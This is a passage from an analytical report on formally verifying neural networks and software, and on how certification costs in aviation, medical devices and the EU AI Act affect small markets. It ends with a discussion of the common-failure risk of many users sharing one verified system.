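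The specification is an unusually clean formula for the next token, so the difficulty lies in verifying the shortcuts that make the software fast. Prefix caching saves the calculations for text that many requests begin with, and the team must prove that reusing them gives the same answer as starting again. Continuous batching lets new requests join a group that the processor is already working on, so the team must also prove that one customer's text never affects another's answer.

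Rounding could complicate even this specification. A computer that keeps three significant digits calculates (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. Fast software often adds numbers in a different order, and when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs. The specification therefore has to fix the order of the additions or set a limit on the error.

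Amazon is building verified tools for Trainium, its AI chip, which Anthropic and other AI companies use. *Toward a Formally Correct Simulator, Assembler, and Verifier* describes the unfinished project, which has about 200,000 lines of Lean, including a model of what the chip's instructions do.

#### Rules for answers and permissions

A small verified network can also screen what people ask a chatbot. EU law requires chatbots to disclose that they aren't human when someone asks. If a classifier reliably recognises that question, ordinary code can supply a fixed answer. The text classifiers in the competition identify this question and medical questions.

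To test the classifier, researchers took a question and generated variants with typos and different wording. A language model turned each variant into 30 numbers. The researchers then drew the smallest box containing all of these points and checked whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in it. It did for only 418 of 1,080 boxes. The 662 failures may overstate the problem, because many points in a box may not correspond to any sentence. But even a successful proof doesn't cover wordings that fall outside the box, or mistakes by the language model that produces the numbers.

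Another approach is to check each answer against formal rules. Amazon introduced a commercial version, called Automated Reasoning checks, in 2024. Suppose a hospital's rule limits paracetamol to 4 grams per person in 24 hours. A language model translates the chatbot's answer into a formula, and a solver checks whether the formula breaks the rule. The solver is reliable, but the translation may be wrong. If the chatbot recommends 1 gram every four hours, or 6 grams a day, and the translation leaves out "every four hours", the answer passes the check.

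Permissions are easier to check because an agent's request already has a precise form, such as "agent A requests read access to chart B". A verified authorization engine like Amazon's can allow or deny it without interpreting prose, and its guarantee holds for every request.

### What aviation regulators ask for

Learned components fit badly into the usual certification process. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, who studied a network that recognises airport runway signs, write that several key aspects of machine learning are incompatible with existing standards. DO-178C, for example, calls for developers to trace their code to requirements, but nobody can say which requirement a particular network weight helps to meet.

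The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, has been developing a different kind of evidence called *learning assurance*. In a 2021 project with the company Daedalean, it worked on a "W-shaped" process. Conventional development is often drawn as a V, with requirements and design on the way down and tests on the way up. The W adds a second V for learning. Developers check the data and the trained network, then convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and check it again. They must show that the conversion preserved every performance guarantee.

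Proofs can contribute to this evidence. EASA and Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, published a 2023 report on using formal methods for learning assurance. Collins also gave the competition its networks for predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts, because it expects to need strong verification methods to get such products approved.

The industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE have been writing a standard for machine learning in aviation. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) used the unfinished drafts to build a case for approving ACAS Xu networks. They warned that parts of the case might have to change because the working group hadn't published anything yet. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and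 Collins, also describe safety-critical uses as still to come. Guidance has kept developing since 2022, so these documents are better evidence of its direction than of today's exact rules.

Developers can avoid some of the difficulty by not relying on the network alone. Pagetti (2023) describes a version of ACAS Xu with a conventional backup for situations where the networks don't reproduce the table well. If the networks disagreed with 1% of the table's entries, the aircraft could store just those entries, about 20 megabytes instead of 2 gigabytes, and use them whenever they apply. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* explores a similar combination. The dosing tool has no such table to use as a backup.

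### What explains the pattern

The record so far looks like this:

| System | Property proved | Size | Users | Who paid or did the work | Deployed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu networks | Advice in particular encounters | 13,000 parameters each | None known | Stanford researchers, then many others | Early prototype |
| Networks for aircraft parts | Stable and sensible predictions near given inputs | Up to 262,000 parameters | None known | Collins and academic teams | Example for future aircraft |
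| Chatbot text classifiers | Variants of a question get the same label | 4,000 parameters | None known | Academic researchers | Research test |
| VGG-16 | Same label after small pixel changes | 138 million parameters | No particular product | Academic researchers | Research test |
| Amazon's authorization engine | Decisions follow the policies | 2,751 lines | Over 200 services | Amazon | Yes |
| Trainium tools | Unfinished | 200,000 lines of Lean | Several AI companies use the chip | Amazon | No |
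| Keystone | None yet | Not yet built | None yet | ARIA | No |
| Models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini | Nothing useful about behaviour | Unpublished | By far the most | – | Yes |

The number of users hardly predicts which neural networks get verified. The verified networks have few users or none, and the most widely used networks have no proofs. The number of users is a better predictor for ordinary software. Amazon chose to verify an engine that hundreds of services share, and Keystone targets a type of software that every language model needs.

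Size, rather than secrecy, is the best explanation for the lack of proofs about leading models. A solver needs a model's weights, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release those of their best models. But anyone can download Llama-2-70B, and nobody has proved that it behaves well either. Size doesn't explain which small networks get verified, though. Phones run many small networks with millions of users, yet researchers have spent years verifying a prototype.

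Every verified system has a clear specification, partly by definition, since nobody can prove a property before stating it. What people can specify explains much of what they prove. Engineers could say what good advice means when another aircraft is directly ahead. Researchers can't define a stop sign in a formula, so for images they mostly settle for showing that small changes don't alter the label.

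Demand from regulators or funders could explain most of the entries in the table. Katz and colleagues chose ACAS Xu partly because certifying it would require strong evidence. Collins wants its products approved, a disclosure law helped to motivate the chatbot classifiers, and ARIA is funding Keystone. But demand alone isn't enough. Many people would pay for a proof that a leading language model is safe, but none exists. A system's size and the difficulty of specifying what to prove seem to determine which proofs are possible, while funders and regulators seem to have the most influence over which of those proofs people attempt.

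If the forty hospitals' tool suggested doses with a network as small as those in ACAS Xu, from five numbers such as weight and kidney function, today's solvers could probably prove or disprove many properties in seconds. The $5,000 per proof assumed earlier would be far too high. If the tool uses a large language model to read the charts, nobody knows how to produce a proof of its advice, however many hospitals share the cost.

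The table is a biased sample of AI systems, however. Solver teams vote on which tests count in the main part of the competition, so they may favour networks that suit their tools. Test designers also remove many cases that are too easy, which makes the success rates a poor guide to ordinary use. Researchers reuse familiar networks to compare results, and failed attempts are less likely to be published.

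Companies may also have verified small networks without publishing the results, so the lack of published proofs for the networks on phones is only weak evidence that none have been verified. The lack of proofs for leading language models is much stronger evidence, because a company that had one would have strong reason to announce it.

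## What certification costs did to small markets

Too few AI systems have been verified to show how the cost of a proof affects people with unusual needs. Certification has a much longer history, and regulators have changed its cost several times. The histories of cockpit instruments, heart pumps and phone apps can therefore show what happens to small markets when a large fixed cost appears or falls.

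Certification resembles a formal proof in the ways that most affect how many copies a maker must sell to break even. The maker pays for it once per design, and a partial approval is worth almost nothing. The price depends on the product's complexity and potential harm, and hardly at all on how many copies are sold. Changing the product can mean paying again.

A company can't sell an uncertified heart pump, but the law doesn't require it to prove software correct before selling it. If a proof is too expensive, the product is usually sold unverified, whereas expensive certification can take it off the market. Certification costs also cover much besides checking software, such as factory inspections and clinical studies. These cases are therefore good evidence about fixed costs in small markets but weaker evidence about proofs.

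### What avionics software costs at each level

The levels in DO-178C, the aviation software standard, run from A, for software that could bring down an airliner, to E, for software that can't affect safety at all. LDRA's *DO-178C Technical Briefing*, by a company that sells testing tools, lists the five levels. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, has published estimates from industry experience of how many lines of code a developer completes per day. They refer to the previous version of the standard, which had the same levels:

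| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Lines per day | Working days per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 3–12 | 83–333 |
| B | Hazardous | 8–20 | 50–125 |
| C | Major | 15–40 | 25–67 |
| D | Minor | 25–64 | 16–40 |
| E | None | No estimate | No estimate |

By these estimates, Level B takes about three times as much work as Level D. The consultancy Solcept quotes much lower figures from Vance Hilderman, 1.3 and 1.5 times. Hilderman co-founded a company that trains people to use the standard, so he has a reason to make compliance look affordable.

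The rates for Level A are surprisingly close to those for a proof written by hand. The seL4 team spent about 13 person-years building and proving its 8,700-line kernel, excluding work on reusable tools. At 220 working days a year, that is three lines a day, the same as EUROCONTROL's slowest rate for Level A. Including the tools, the rate is a little under two lines a day. The comparison somewhat favors the proof, because the seL4 figure doesn't include approval by any authority.

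Costs in dollars are harder to trust. Real-Time Innovations puts the cost of certifying avionics software under DO-178C at about $100 per line "in some cases". The company sells communication software that comes with its certification evidence, so it benefits if writing your own looks expensive. The figure is still plausible, because EUROCONTROL's rates for Level A work out at $53 to $212 per line if a person-year costs $140,000, as in the 2014 accounts for seL4.

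Part of this cost recurs. Rebecca Morrison of RTCA, the body that publishes the standard, told Avionics that retesting is one of the biggest costs, and that developers can avoid some of it by showing that a change to one part can't affect the others. Approvals in several countries add more. At the avionics maker Rockwell Collins, they helped to push the cost of certification above the cost of developing the products for the first time, according to Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?*

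### Instruments for small aircraft

A pilot flying in cloud can't see the horizon and relies on an attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level and the nose is up or down. In many light aircraft, this was a mechanical gyroscope driven by a vacuum pump, and pilots trained for its failure. Electronic displays were more reliable, but they cost $10,000 to $20,000 plus installation, according to *Cheaper, safer, better*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. Tens of thousands of owners paid that, but it made little sense to spend so much on an aircraft worth as little as an old Cessna 172.

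Approval accounted for much of the price. Bill Stone, a manager at the avionics maker Garmin, gave AOPA rough estimates. A product that costs a couple of million dollars to develop under a simpler industry standard might cost $8 million to $10 million with full approval for aircraft under 6,000 pounds. With approval for every aircraft under Part 23, the US rules for small airplanes, it might cost $20 million. Stone said the pilot would notice no difference in performance.

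If full approval adds $7 million to the maker's costs, that is $350 per unit when the maker sells 20,000 units and $7,000 per unit when it sells 1,000. With $7,000 added to the cost of each unit, the owner of a cheap aircraft will probably keep the gyroscope.

Amateurs who build their own aircraft don't have to buy certified instruments, so the prices of certified and uncertified ones can be compared. Plane & Pilot's *Why Panel-Mount (TSO) Avionics Cost So Much* cites a presentation in which certified electronic displays cost more than five times as much as comparable uncertified ones. Some of that gap may reflect differences in build quality, and the people who quote such ratios often want lighter rules.

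Garmin's G5, a small electronic attitude indicator, is better evidence because Garmin sold nearly the same device for amateur-built and certified aircraft. The version for amateur-built aircraft cost less than $2,000, and the later version for certified aircraft cost only a little more than $2,000. AOPA says comparable equipment for certified aircraft would previously have cost tens of thousands of dollars.

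The price gap almost disappeared because the FAA changed what it checked. Makers normally had to follow DO-178, which meant documenting and testing the software line by line. For the G5, Garmin tested the finished box against an industry standard published by ASTM, and the FAA didn't require anyone to examine the code. Stone argued that this was enough for such a simple device. The FAA also began to accept that a faulty instrument in a four-seat aircraft puts fewer people at risk than one in a Boeing 737.

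In July 2016, the FAA published a policy on *non-required safety enhancing equipment*, or NORSEE. The FAA's *Regulatory Roadblock Reduction* lists terrain warnings, autopilots and attitude indicators as examples. Makers can choose which industry standard to design to, but the equipment's benefits must outweigh its risks, and its failure shouldn't make a flight less safe. The FAA's *Aftermarket Safety Equipment* stresses that the policy does not bypass certification.

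AeroVonics, which makes cockpit instruments, said NORSEE had cut its cost of developing products and bringing them to market by about 90%, according to Runway Girl Network. This is one company's account of a policy it benefits from, but if it is roughly right, a maker could break even with a tenth as many buyers.

The 2017 rewrite of Part 23, a much larger reform, doesn't explain these prices. AOPA's article on the G5 credits FAA officials, who reinterpreted the existing rules, and says the rewrite played almost no part. The rewrite covers airplanes of up to 19,000 pounds and 19 passenger seats, and replaces detailed design rules with required results. For example, the FAA could specify how strong an impact people must survive in an emergency landing, instead of specifying the seats. A slow aircraft might then need only airbags. AOPA's *Better equipment for less* reports that the committee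 behind the rewrite wanted to double safety and halve the cost of bringing a product to market.

### Whether pilots became safer

Cheaper instruments help only if pilots install them and then have fewer accidents. There is some evidence that pilots did install them. The FAA says angle-of-attack indicators, which help pilots avoid stalling, became more popular in small aircraft mainly because a 2014 policy made approval simpler, but the FAA doesn't say how many pilots bought one.

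The evidence on accidents is less direct. Earl Lawrence, then manager of the FAA's Small Airplane Directorate, credited handheld GPS units with helping to reduce accidents in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground. These units don't meet the certification rules. Lawrence had no obvious reason to exaggerate the benefits of equipment the FAA hadn't approved, but many other things affect accident rates.

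Daniel Howell and Jennifer King of Regulus Group studied ADS-B In, which shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. Runway Girl Network reports that they found much lower accident rates among aircraft equipped with it, but that less than 20% of the general aviation and air taxi fleet had it in 2018. Owners who pay for optional safety equipment may also be more careful pilots, so ADS-B In probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Certification isn't necessarily the reason so few aircraft had it.

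Uncertified equipment has risks. The Plane & Pilot columnist once saw a portable GPS show the aircraft hundreds of miles from its actual position. On another flight, an iPad went blank just as the aircraft entered cloud. The columnist still found no evidence that uncertified avionics had contributed to accidents. That is only mildly reassuring, because investigators can't always tell what a small aircraft's screens were showing before it crashed.

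The G5 supports the claim that a high fixed cost can keep a useful product out of a small market, and that cutting the cost can bring it in. But many pilots who couldn't afford certified displays kept their old gyroscopes or carried an uncertified handheld device instead of switching to one of a few popular designs.

### Devices for few patients

The price of getting a medical device approved in the EU went up. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which took effect in 2021, replaced rules from the 1990s after concerns about safety problems and insufficient data. Makers of most kinds of device need approval from a *notified body*, an organisation that a government has authorised to assess products, before they can sell them. MedTech Dive reports that older devices have until 2027 or 2028 to comply, depending on their risk.

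*Minimal Access in Pediatric Surgery* reports that an EU assessment costs about €133,000 more than one by the US Food and Drug Administration and takes 17 to 23 months longer. The extra cost comes to about €33 per hospital if 4,000 hospitals buy the device, but about €3,300 if only forty do, and the maker also goes without revenue for well over a year. The article also reports that makers prefer to discontinue devices for children and concentrate on more profitable products.

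Surveys suggest that withdrawals linked to certification may affect 6% to 30% of devices. According to *Evaluating the impact of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR) on mortality*, these are particularly devices for small groups of patients with few or no alternatives. The fixed-cost theory predicts this pattern, but the range is too wide to say how large the problem is.

*Impact of the new European medical device regulation on digital health manufacturers* covers products more like the dosing tool. Of the 35 companies in its survey, 8 had discontinued a product because of the MDR, 6 had cancelled a launch, and 10 were at least considering closing down. Companies with complaints may have been more likely to respond, and a company can easily say it is considering closing without doing so. The most convincing answers came from 6 companies that had withdrawn or were withdrawing at least one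 product from the EU while still selling it elsewhere, so those products evidently still had buyers.

Some withdrawals may have protected patients by removing devices whose makers couldn't show that they were safe. An official evaluation concluded that the rules had strengthened safety and performance but often imposed disproportionate costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *European Commission Proposes Simplifying the Rules on EU Medical and In Vitro*. About 90% of European medical technology companies are small or medium-sized, so many have few products over which to spread those costs. There were also too few notified bodies at first, which caused delays for everyone.

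In December 2025, the European Commission proposed simpler rules. Amand-Eeckhout (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, lists delays in patients' access to devices among the problems the proposal is meant to solve.

### Privacy rules and security certificates

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), also imposed costs that large companies could bear more easily. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, the websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%.

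The websites may have trusted Google and Facebook to comply with the law, or expected regulators to trust them. This mechanism differs from a small supplier failing to cover its fixed costs, and is closer to the idea that assurance leads users to choose a few designs. The overall rise in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, although the effect lasted longer among advertising suppliers.

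The effect on apps seems to have been larger. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues estimated that the law caused about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear and halved the arrival of new ones. Their model implies that consumers lose about a third of the value they get from apps, because some of the missing newcomers would have become popular. The estimate doesn't count any benefit from better privacy.

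Security certificates show where companies pay for expensive assurance. At EAL6, the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, developers must write a formal model of the product's security policy. At EAL7, the highest, they must also describe parts of the design formally and show that the descriptions agree. Most EAL6 certificates go to chips for products such as bank cards and passports, which manufacturers make in very large numbers. This fits the prediction about wide use, although banks and governments also insist on certified chips.

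EAL7 fits it less well. Products certified at this level include *data diodes*, which let data flow into a protected network but not out of it. They have few buyers, mainly governments and operators of critical infrastructure. But a data diode is simple enough to analyse thoroughly, and a leak could be disastrous, so the potential loss at each site justifies the cost of certification even though there are few sites.

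### What the EU AI Act may cost

The EU AI Act will require something like certification for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, document the system, arrange human oversight and run a quality management system. They don't have to prove anything formally. Because the work on technical standards was late, lawmakers postponed these duties in July 2026 with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). This is the current timetable:

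| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that assess students |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in products that certain EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Final date for high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A system on sale before the rules take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless public authorities are meant to use it. This gives the developer of a specialised tool a reason to leave an old version unchanged, even if a new one would be safer.

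A dosing tool would probably come under the 2028 date. But Medical Device Network reports that the Commission's proposal on medical devices would also remove these devices from the Act's high-risk rules. The European Parliament's health committee has backed most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, but its final form is undecided.

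Cost estimates differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about what a company already does. The Commission estimated about €10,000 for a company that follows standard business procedures, plus €3,000 to €7,500 in some cases to have the system checked. The think tank CEPS, which carried out a study for the Commission, estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) emphasises that only companies without such a system would pay the full amount. The German AI Association estimates €300,000 a year, a figure that The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites in arguing against the Act.

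If forty hospitals shared these costs over three years, each would pay roughly this much:

| Assumption | Total over three years | Per hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The developer already follows standard procedures | €13,000–17,500 | €325–440 |
| The developer needs a new quality management system | €407,000–544,000 | €10,200–13,600 |
| The industry association is right | €900,000 | €22,500 |

The developer of a dosing tool is probably closest to the first row, because the MDR already requires a quality management system. These figures are forecasts, since the duties haven't started. Costs could rise if the standards are still missing in 2028. Companies that answered a Commission survey expected to pay about a third more, on average, without the standards.

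CEPS published its clarification because another think tank had used the study to claim that the Act would cost Europe more than €30 billion by 2025. That calculation applied a 17% compliance cost to all spending on AI. CEPS had assumed that only 10% of systems would be high-risk, and that the full 17% would apply only to companies that did not yet meet any of the requirements.

The Act puts its heaviest duties on uses that could do serious harm, so the mail assistant might not count as high-risk, even with four million users. The forty hospitals may therefore end up with better-documented software than the mail assistant's users. The law can bring assurance to a small market in this way, provided the developer stays in it.

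### What each remedy gives up

Governments and companies have tried several ways to help small markets, and each involves a different sacrifice:

| Remedy | Example | What someone gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter approval | NORSEE | Close examination of the software |
| Duties tiered by company size | Simplified documents under the AI Act | Some detail, even where the risk is high |
| Exemptions for rare uses | Devices for rare conditions | Evidence from before patients use the device |
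| Public funding | ARIA's 2026 call | Public money that could go elsewhere |
| Free proofs for open-source software | Claude's no-crash proofs | The user's choice of what to prove |

#### Lighter approval

NORSEE works best when a failure leaves the user no worse off than before. A pilot whose optional GPS fails can fall back on the required compass. A tool that suggests doses is similar only as long as pharmacists check each suggestion carefully. If they come to trust the tool and check less carefully, more of its errors will reach patients. A maker could reduce this risk by proving that the tool never suggests a dose above a set ceiling and relying on ordinary tests for everything else, which would cost far less than proving the whole tool correct.

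#### Duties tiered by size

The AI Act lets small and medium-sized companies submit simplified technical documents, and notified bodies must accept them. The July 2026 amendment extended this to larger companies with fewer than 750 employees. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these companies must also have a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet below €129 million. The Commission expected the simpler documents to save each of them about €2,000 per high-risk system, or €50 for each of the forty hospitals.

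This relief depends on the size of the company, not on how many people use the product. A large company that serves forty hospitals gets none, while a start-up with ten million users may qualify. The relief is therefore a poor way to help niche users, though a reasonable way to help small companies compete.

Reducing paperwork might not reduce safety by much. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a vendor that must make its AI system open enough to inspection to satisfy buyers, and then decides how much to spend on preventing harm. In their example, the system has a 60% chance of causing harm if the vendor does nothing. When customers can't easily switch and there are no independent audits, the vendor spends enough to reduce the chance to 37%. Making it easier to switch reduces it to 27%, and adding independent audits reduces it to zero. In every case,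 the vendor meets exactly the minimum standard for openness.

Judging by these numbers, which are only illustrative, regulators could ask small vendors for fewer documents if auditors kept full access to the vendors' systems. A machine-checked proof would also help, although the vendor could choose to prove a theorem that doesn't matter much to patients.

#### Exemptions for rare uses

EU guidance from 2024 allows makers of *orphan devices* to start selling them with limited clinical data if, among other conditions, they show that the benefits justify the risks. As *Early and accelerated access programs for medical devices in the European Union* explains, an orphan device treats a condition that affects at most 12,000 people a year in the EU. Existing treatments must also be insufficient, or the device must work better than they do. *Medical device development and innovation for rare and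 pediatric populations* notes that the MDR includes no incentives for makers of such devices, unlike the rules in the United States and Japan.

The Berlin Heart EXCOR, a German heart pump for children, shows how an exemption can lead to fuller evidence. Doctors in Europe had used the pump since the 1990s. According to *Orphan medical devices*, the US allowed it under an exemption in 2011 because a study of 48 children indicated a "probable benefit". The US gave it full approval in 2017, after longer-term evidence had accumulated. In the EU, its manufacturer now faces the cost of recertifying it under the MDR.

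Children who need such a pump may die without it, so accepting weaker evidence makes sense. But 48 patients can't reveal rare failures. If none of the 48 had suffered some particular malfunction, its true rate could still be as high as about 6%, since

$$(1 - 0.06)^{48} \approx 0.05$$

Proving that the pump's software never sets a speed outside safe limits takes the same work for 48 children as for 48,000. The proof could rule out some of the failures that such a small clinical study would miss, though it wouldn't replace the study, which also has to show whether children live longer. Formal verification may therefore be worth more to makers of orphan devices than you would expect from their sales.

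The orphan rule wouldn't help the forty hospitals because, although their software is unusual, they receive well over a million dose suggestions a year for patients with many common conditions.

#### Public funding

A grant can fund a proof that is worth its cost to everyone combined but unprofitable to sell. In the earlier example, the developer of a $3 million proof could earn only $2 million from the forty hospitals, so a $1 million grant would cover the rest. To judge whether the grant was justified, officials would need to know what the proof was worth, and the hospitals would have a reason to exaggerate its value.

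Governments can also pay the buyers. From 2016, the FAA offered 20,000 rebates of $500 to owners of small aircraft who installed ADS-B Out, which broadcasts an aircraft's position. Owners had reserved all of the rebates by May 2019, which committed the FAA to paying up to $10 million. But the equipment was about to become compulsory in most controlled airspace, so many of these owners would have bought it anyway. Rebates also do little when no manufacturer has made the product yet.

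ARIA's call, which funds the Keystone project, pays the fixed cost directly. This is probably a good use of public money, because one grant can benefit thousands of systems. The grant would help the forty hospitals if they ran their model on Keystone, but it wouldn't pay for a proof of their dose limits.

#### Free proofs for open-source software

Users of the 123 open-source libraries that Anthropic and Theorem worked on paid nothing for the no-crash proofs, but they had no say in what the two companies proved. A hospital supplier with closed software benefits only if it uses one of those libraries.

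Extending the offer to less popular projects would be cheap. At the earlier rough estimate of $3,500 to $17,000 in computing per proof, no-crash proofs for 100 niche programs would cost $350,000 to $1.7 million. By comparison, Stone's estimate is that full approval could add $6 million or more to the cost of a single cockpit instrument. Someone would still have to write suitable tests for programs that lack them and repair the proofs as the programs change.

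## Whether shared verified systems raise the risk of common failure

A hospital that can't get its own dosing tool verified might switch to a verified one that many other hospitals use. If enough hospitals did this, a flaw that the proof didn't cover could affect all of them at once. Proofs would cause this problem only if they led users to adopt fewer designs and sharing a verified design were riskier than using separate unverified ones.

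### Whether proofs have moved users

Little evidence so far suggests that users converge on a system because it has been proved correct. The C compiler CompCert has had a proof since 2009, but GCC and LLVM remain far more widely used. John Regehr, who helped build the testing tool Csmith, ran two million random programs through CompCert, GCC and Clang (LLVM's C compiler). He found one error in GCC and none in the others, and asked why anyone would then choose CompCert. One reason is that CompCert produces faster code than GCC and Clang do with their optimisers switched off, as they were in these tests. Another is that developers of safety-critical software need to argue that their compiler introduced no flaws. These reasons matter to makers of nuclear plant generators and flight computers, but not to most programmers.

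In cryptography, verified code has reached far more people. Mozilla added code from HACL*, a verified library, to Firefox in 2017, and Chrome uses code from a similar project, Fiat Cryptography. But people didn't change browsers to get it, and both browsers kept their own cryptographic libraries. Amazon's verified authorization engine didn't reduce the number of designs either, since it replaced an engine that Amazon's services already shared. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2023) still describes considerable disagreement about how practical such systems are.

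Software markets have become concentrated for reasons other than formal verification. Lawfare's *The Cyber Monoculture Risk* explains that nearly every company uses a single operating system and email server, mostly because one system is cheaper to maintain and train staff on. For large AI models, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, attribute concentration to the cost of training, the scarcity of good data and talent, and users' preference for one product that does everything. They propose sending each question to a suitable specialised model instead. Most of them work for a company with an interest in that approach, but the costs they describe are real.

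When people already share an unverified design, as they often do, a proof can only help. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The program had tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, the kind of error that a no-crash proof rules out. Such a proof would have made the software safer without increasing the number of people who relied on it.

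If a regulator accepted only verified dosing tools and the market offered only one, every hospital would have to buy that tool or go without one.

### A thousand sites

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a different dosing tool, and each tool has an independent 1% chance of a serious failure each year. They could all switch to one verified tool, which has a 0.1% chance each year of failing in every hospital at once and otherwise never fails.

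| | 1,000 separate designs | One shared verified design |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures in a year | 10 | 1 |
| Chance of no failures | About 1 in 23,000 | 99.9% |
| Chance of more than 25 failures | Less than 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | 1 in 10<sup>2000</sup> | 0.1% |

The shared design prevents nine failures out of ten on average, but over 30 years it has a 3% chance of failing everywhere. Whether the hospitals should accept that depends on how losses grow with the number of failures. Suppose a year with *k* failures costs *k*<sup>*a*</sup> times as much as a single failure. The expected yearly loss from the shared design is then

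$$0.001 \times 1000^{a}$$

and the two options compare like this:

| If twice as many failures cost | *a* | Separate designs | Shared design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2.8 times as much | 1.5 | 33 | 32 |
| Four times as much | 2 | 110 | 1,000 |

Each hospital is one-tenth as likely to suffer a failure with the shared tool. Sharing is therefore better unless a failure does each hospital more than ten times as much harm when all the others fail too.

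Hospitals are worse off in some ways if their dosing tools all fail at once than if they fail at different times. A hospital whose tool fails alone can borrow pharmacists from its neighbours or send patients to them, but not if the neighbours' tools fail the same morning. On the other hand, one team can find and fix a shared fault for everyone, while failures in ten different tools need ten investigations. If pharmacists can still work out doses by hand, simultaneous failures seem unlikely to do ten times as much harm as separate ones. A tenfold increase is much more plausible for power stations or payment systems, where one site's failure can bring down others.

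The shared tool's 0.1% failure rate is also much harder to check than the separate tools' 1%. Over ten years, the separate tools would fail about 100 times, which is enough to measure their failure rate fairly well. The shared tool would probably not fail at all, but even a tool with a 26% chance of failing each year would have about a 5% chance of going ten years without a failure. A thousand hospitals using the shared tool provide no more evidence than one, because they all fail together. The hospitals would therefore have to rely on the proof and its assumptions.

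Attackers could also raise the yearly chance of a common failure. A flaw that gives access to 1,000 hospitals is worth much more to a criminal than a flaw that gives access to one, so more people will look for it. If this raised the chance to 1%, the shared design would have as many expected hospital failures as the separate designs, but they would all happen at the same time.

### The dispute over software monoculture

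The best-known warning about monoculture, *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), concerned Microsoft. It pointed out that spare computers protect against random faults but not against an attack that works on every computer. Worms such as Slammer and Nimda spread quickly because the next machine was very likely to be running the software they attacked. Geer and colleagues thought the risk was growing faster than the number of computers, which corresponds to an *a* above 1. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a critical industry or in government.

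The trade association that published the report had warned about software monopolies during the US antitrust case against Microsoft, so it wasn't neutral. Much of the argument also wouldn't apply to a small verified kernel, because Geer and colleagues blamed the number of flaws in Windows on its complexity and on how tightly Microsoft had tied its products together. But any flaw in a verified kernel would still be in every copy.

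Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the report, later had second thoughts. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (Schneier, 2010), he noted that the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, because computers with the same operating system still have different settings, firewalls and updates. He also argued that diversity is expensive, since a company that runs two operating systems needs experts in both, and that two designs are only slightly better than one. A network that contains both also gives attackers two ways in. This matters less for hospitals with separate networks, where breaking into one doesn't open the others.

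Ken Birman and Fred Schneider reached a more detailed defence of monoculture after a 2007 workshop for the US Air Force, which planned to put nearly identical software on all its desktop computers. Their report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), separates three kinds of attack. The last column of this table extends their analysis to verified software:

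| What the attack exploits | Effect of a monoculture | What a proof could add |
|---|---|---|
| Bad settings | Helps, because experts can prepare one good configuration for everyone | Little, unless the proof covers the settings |
| Flaws in the software | Hurts, because every copy has the same flaws | Rules out flaws that violate the specification |
| One computer's misplaced trust in another | Can help, because in a diverse network one weak machine can expose the rest | Limits on what a compromised program can reach |

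The workshop participants believed that bad settings were the most common weakness, though they had no data to confirm it. If they were right, sharing a verified system could itself help hospitals. For example, experts could check one standard setup for the infusion pump, so that no engineer accidentally gave the AI a direct channel to the driver.

In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) recommend combining a monoculture with automated diversity to protect against software flaws. For instance, an operating system can load the same program at different memory addresses on each computer, so that an attack written for one layout usually fails on another. This complements a proof by making memory errors in the unverified parts of the system harder to exploit.

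When automated diversity defeats an attack, the program often still crashes. That protects a patient's records, but it may harm the patient if the program controls an infusion pump. Automated diversity also can't correct a wrong specification. If the dosing rule is wrong, every copy of the program will calculate the same wrong dose, wherever it is in memory.

Birman and Schneider also warned about software that lets several servers share one computer, because an attacker who compromises it controls all of those servers. A kernel like seL4 is in a similar position, which makes it a good candidate for a proof but also makes any remaining flaw unusually dangerous.

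### When organisations share an algorithm

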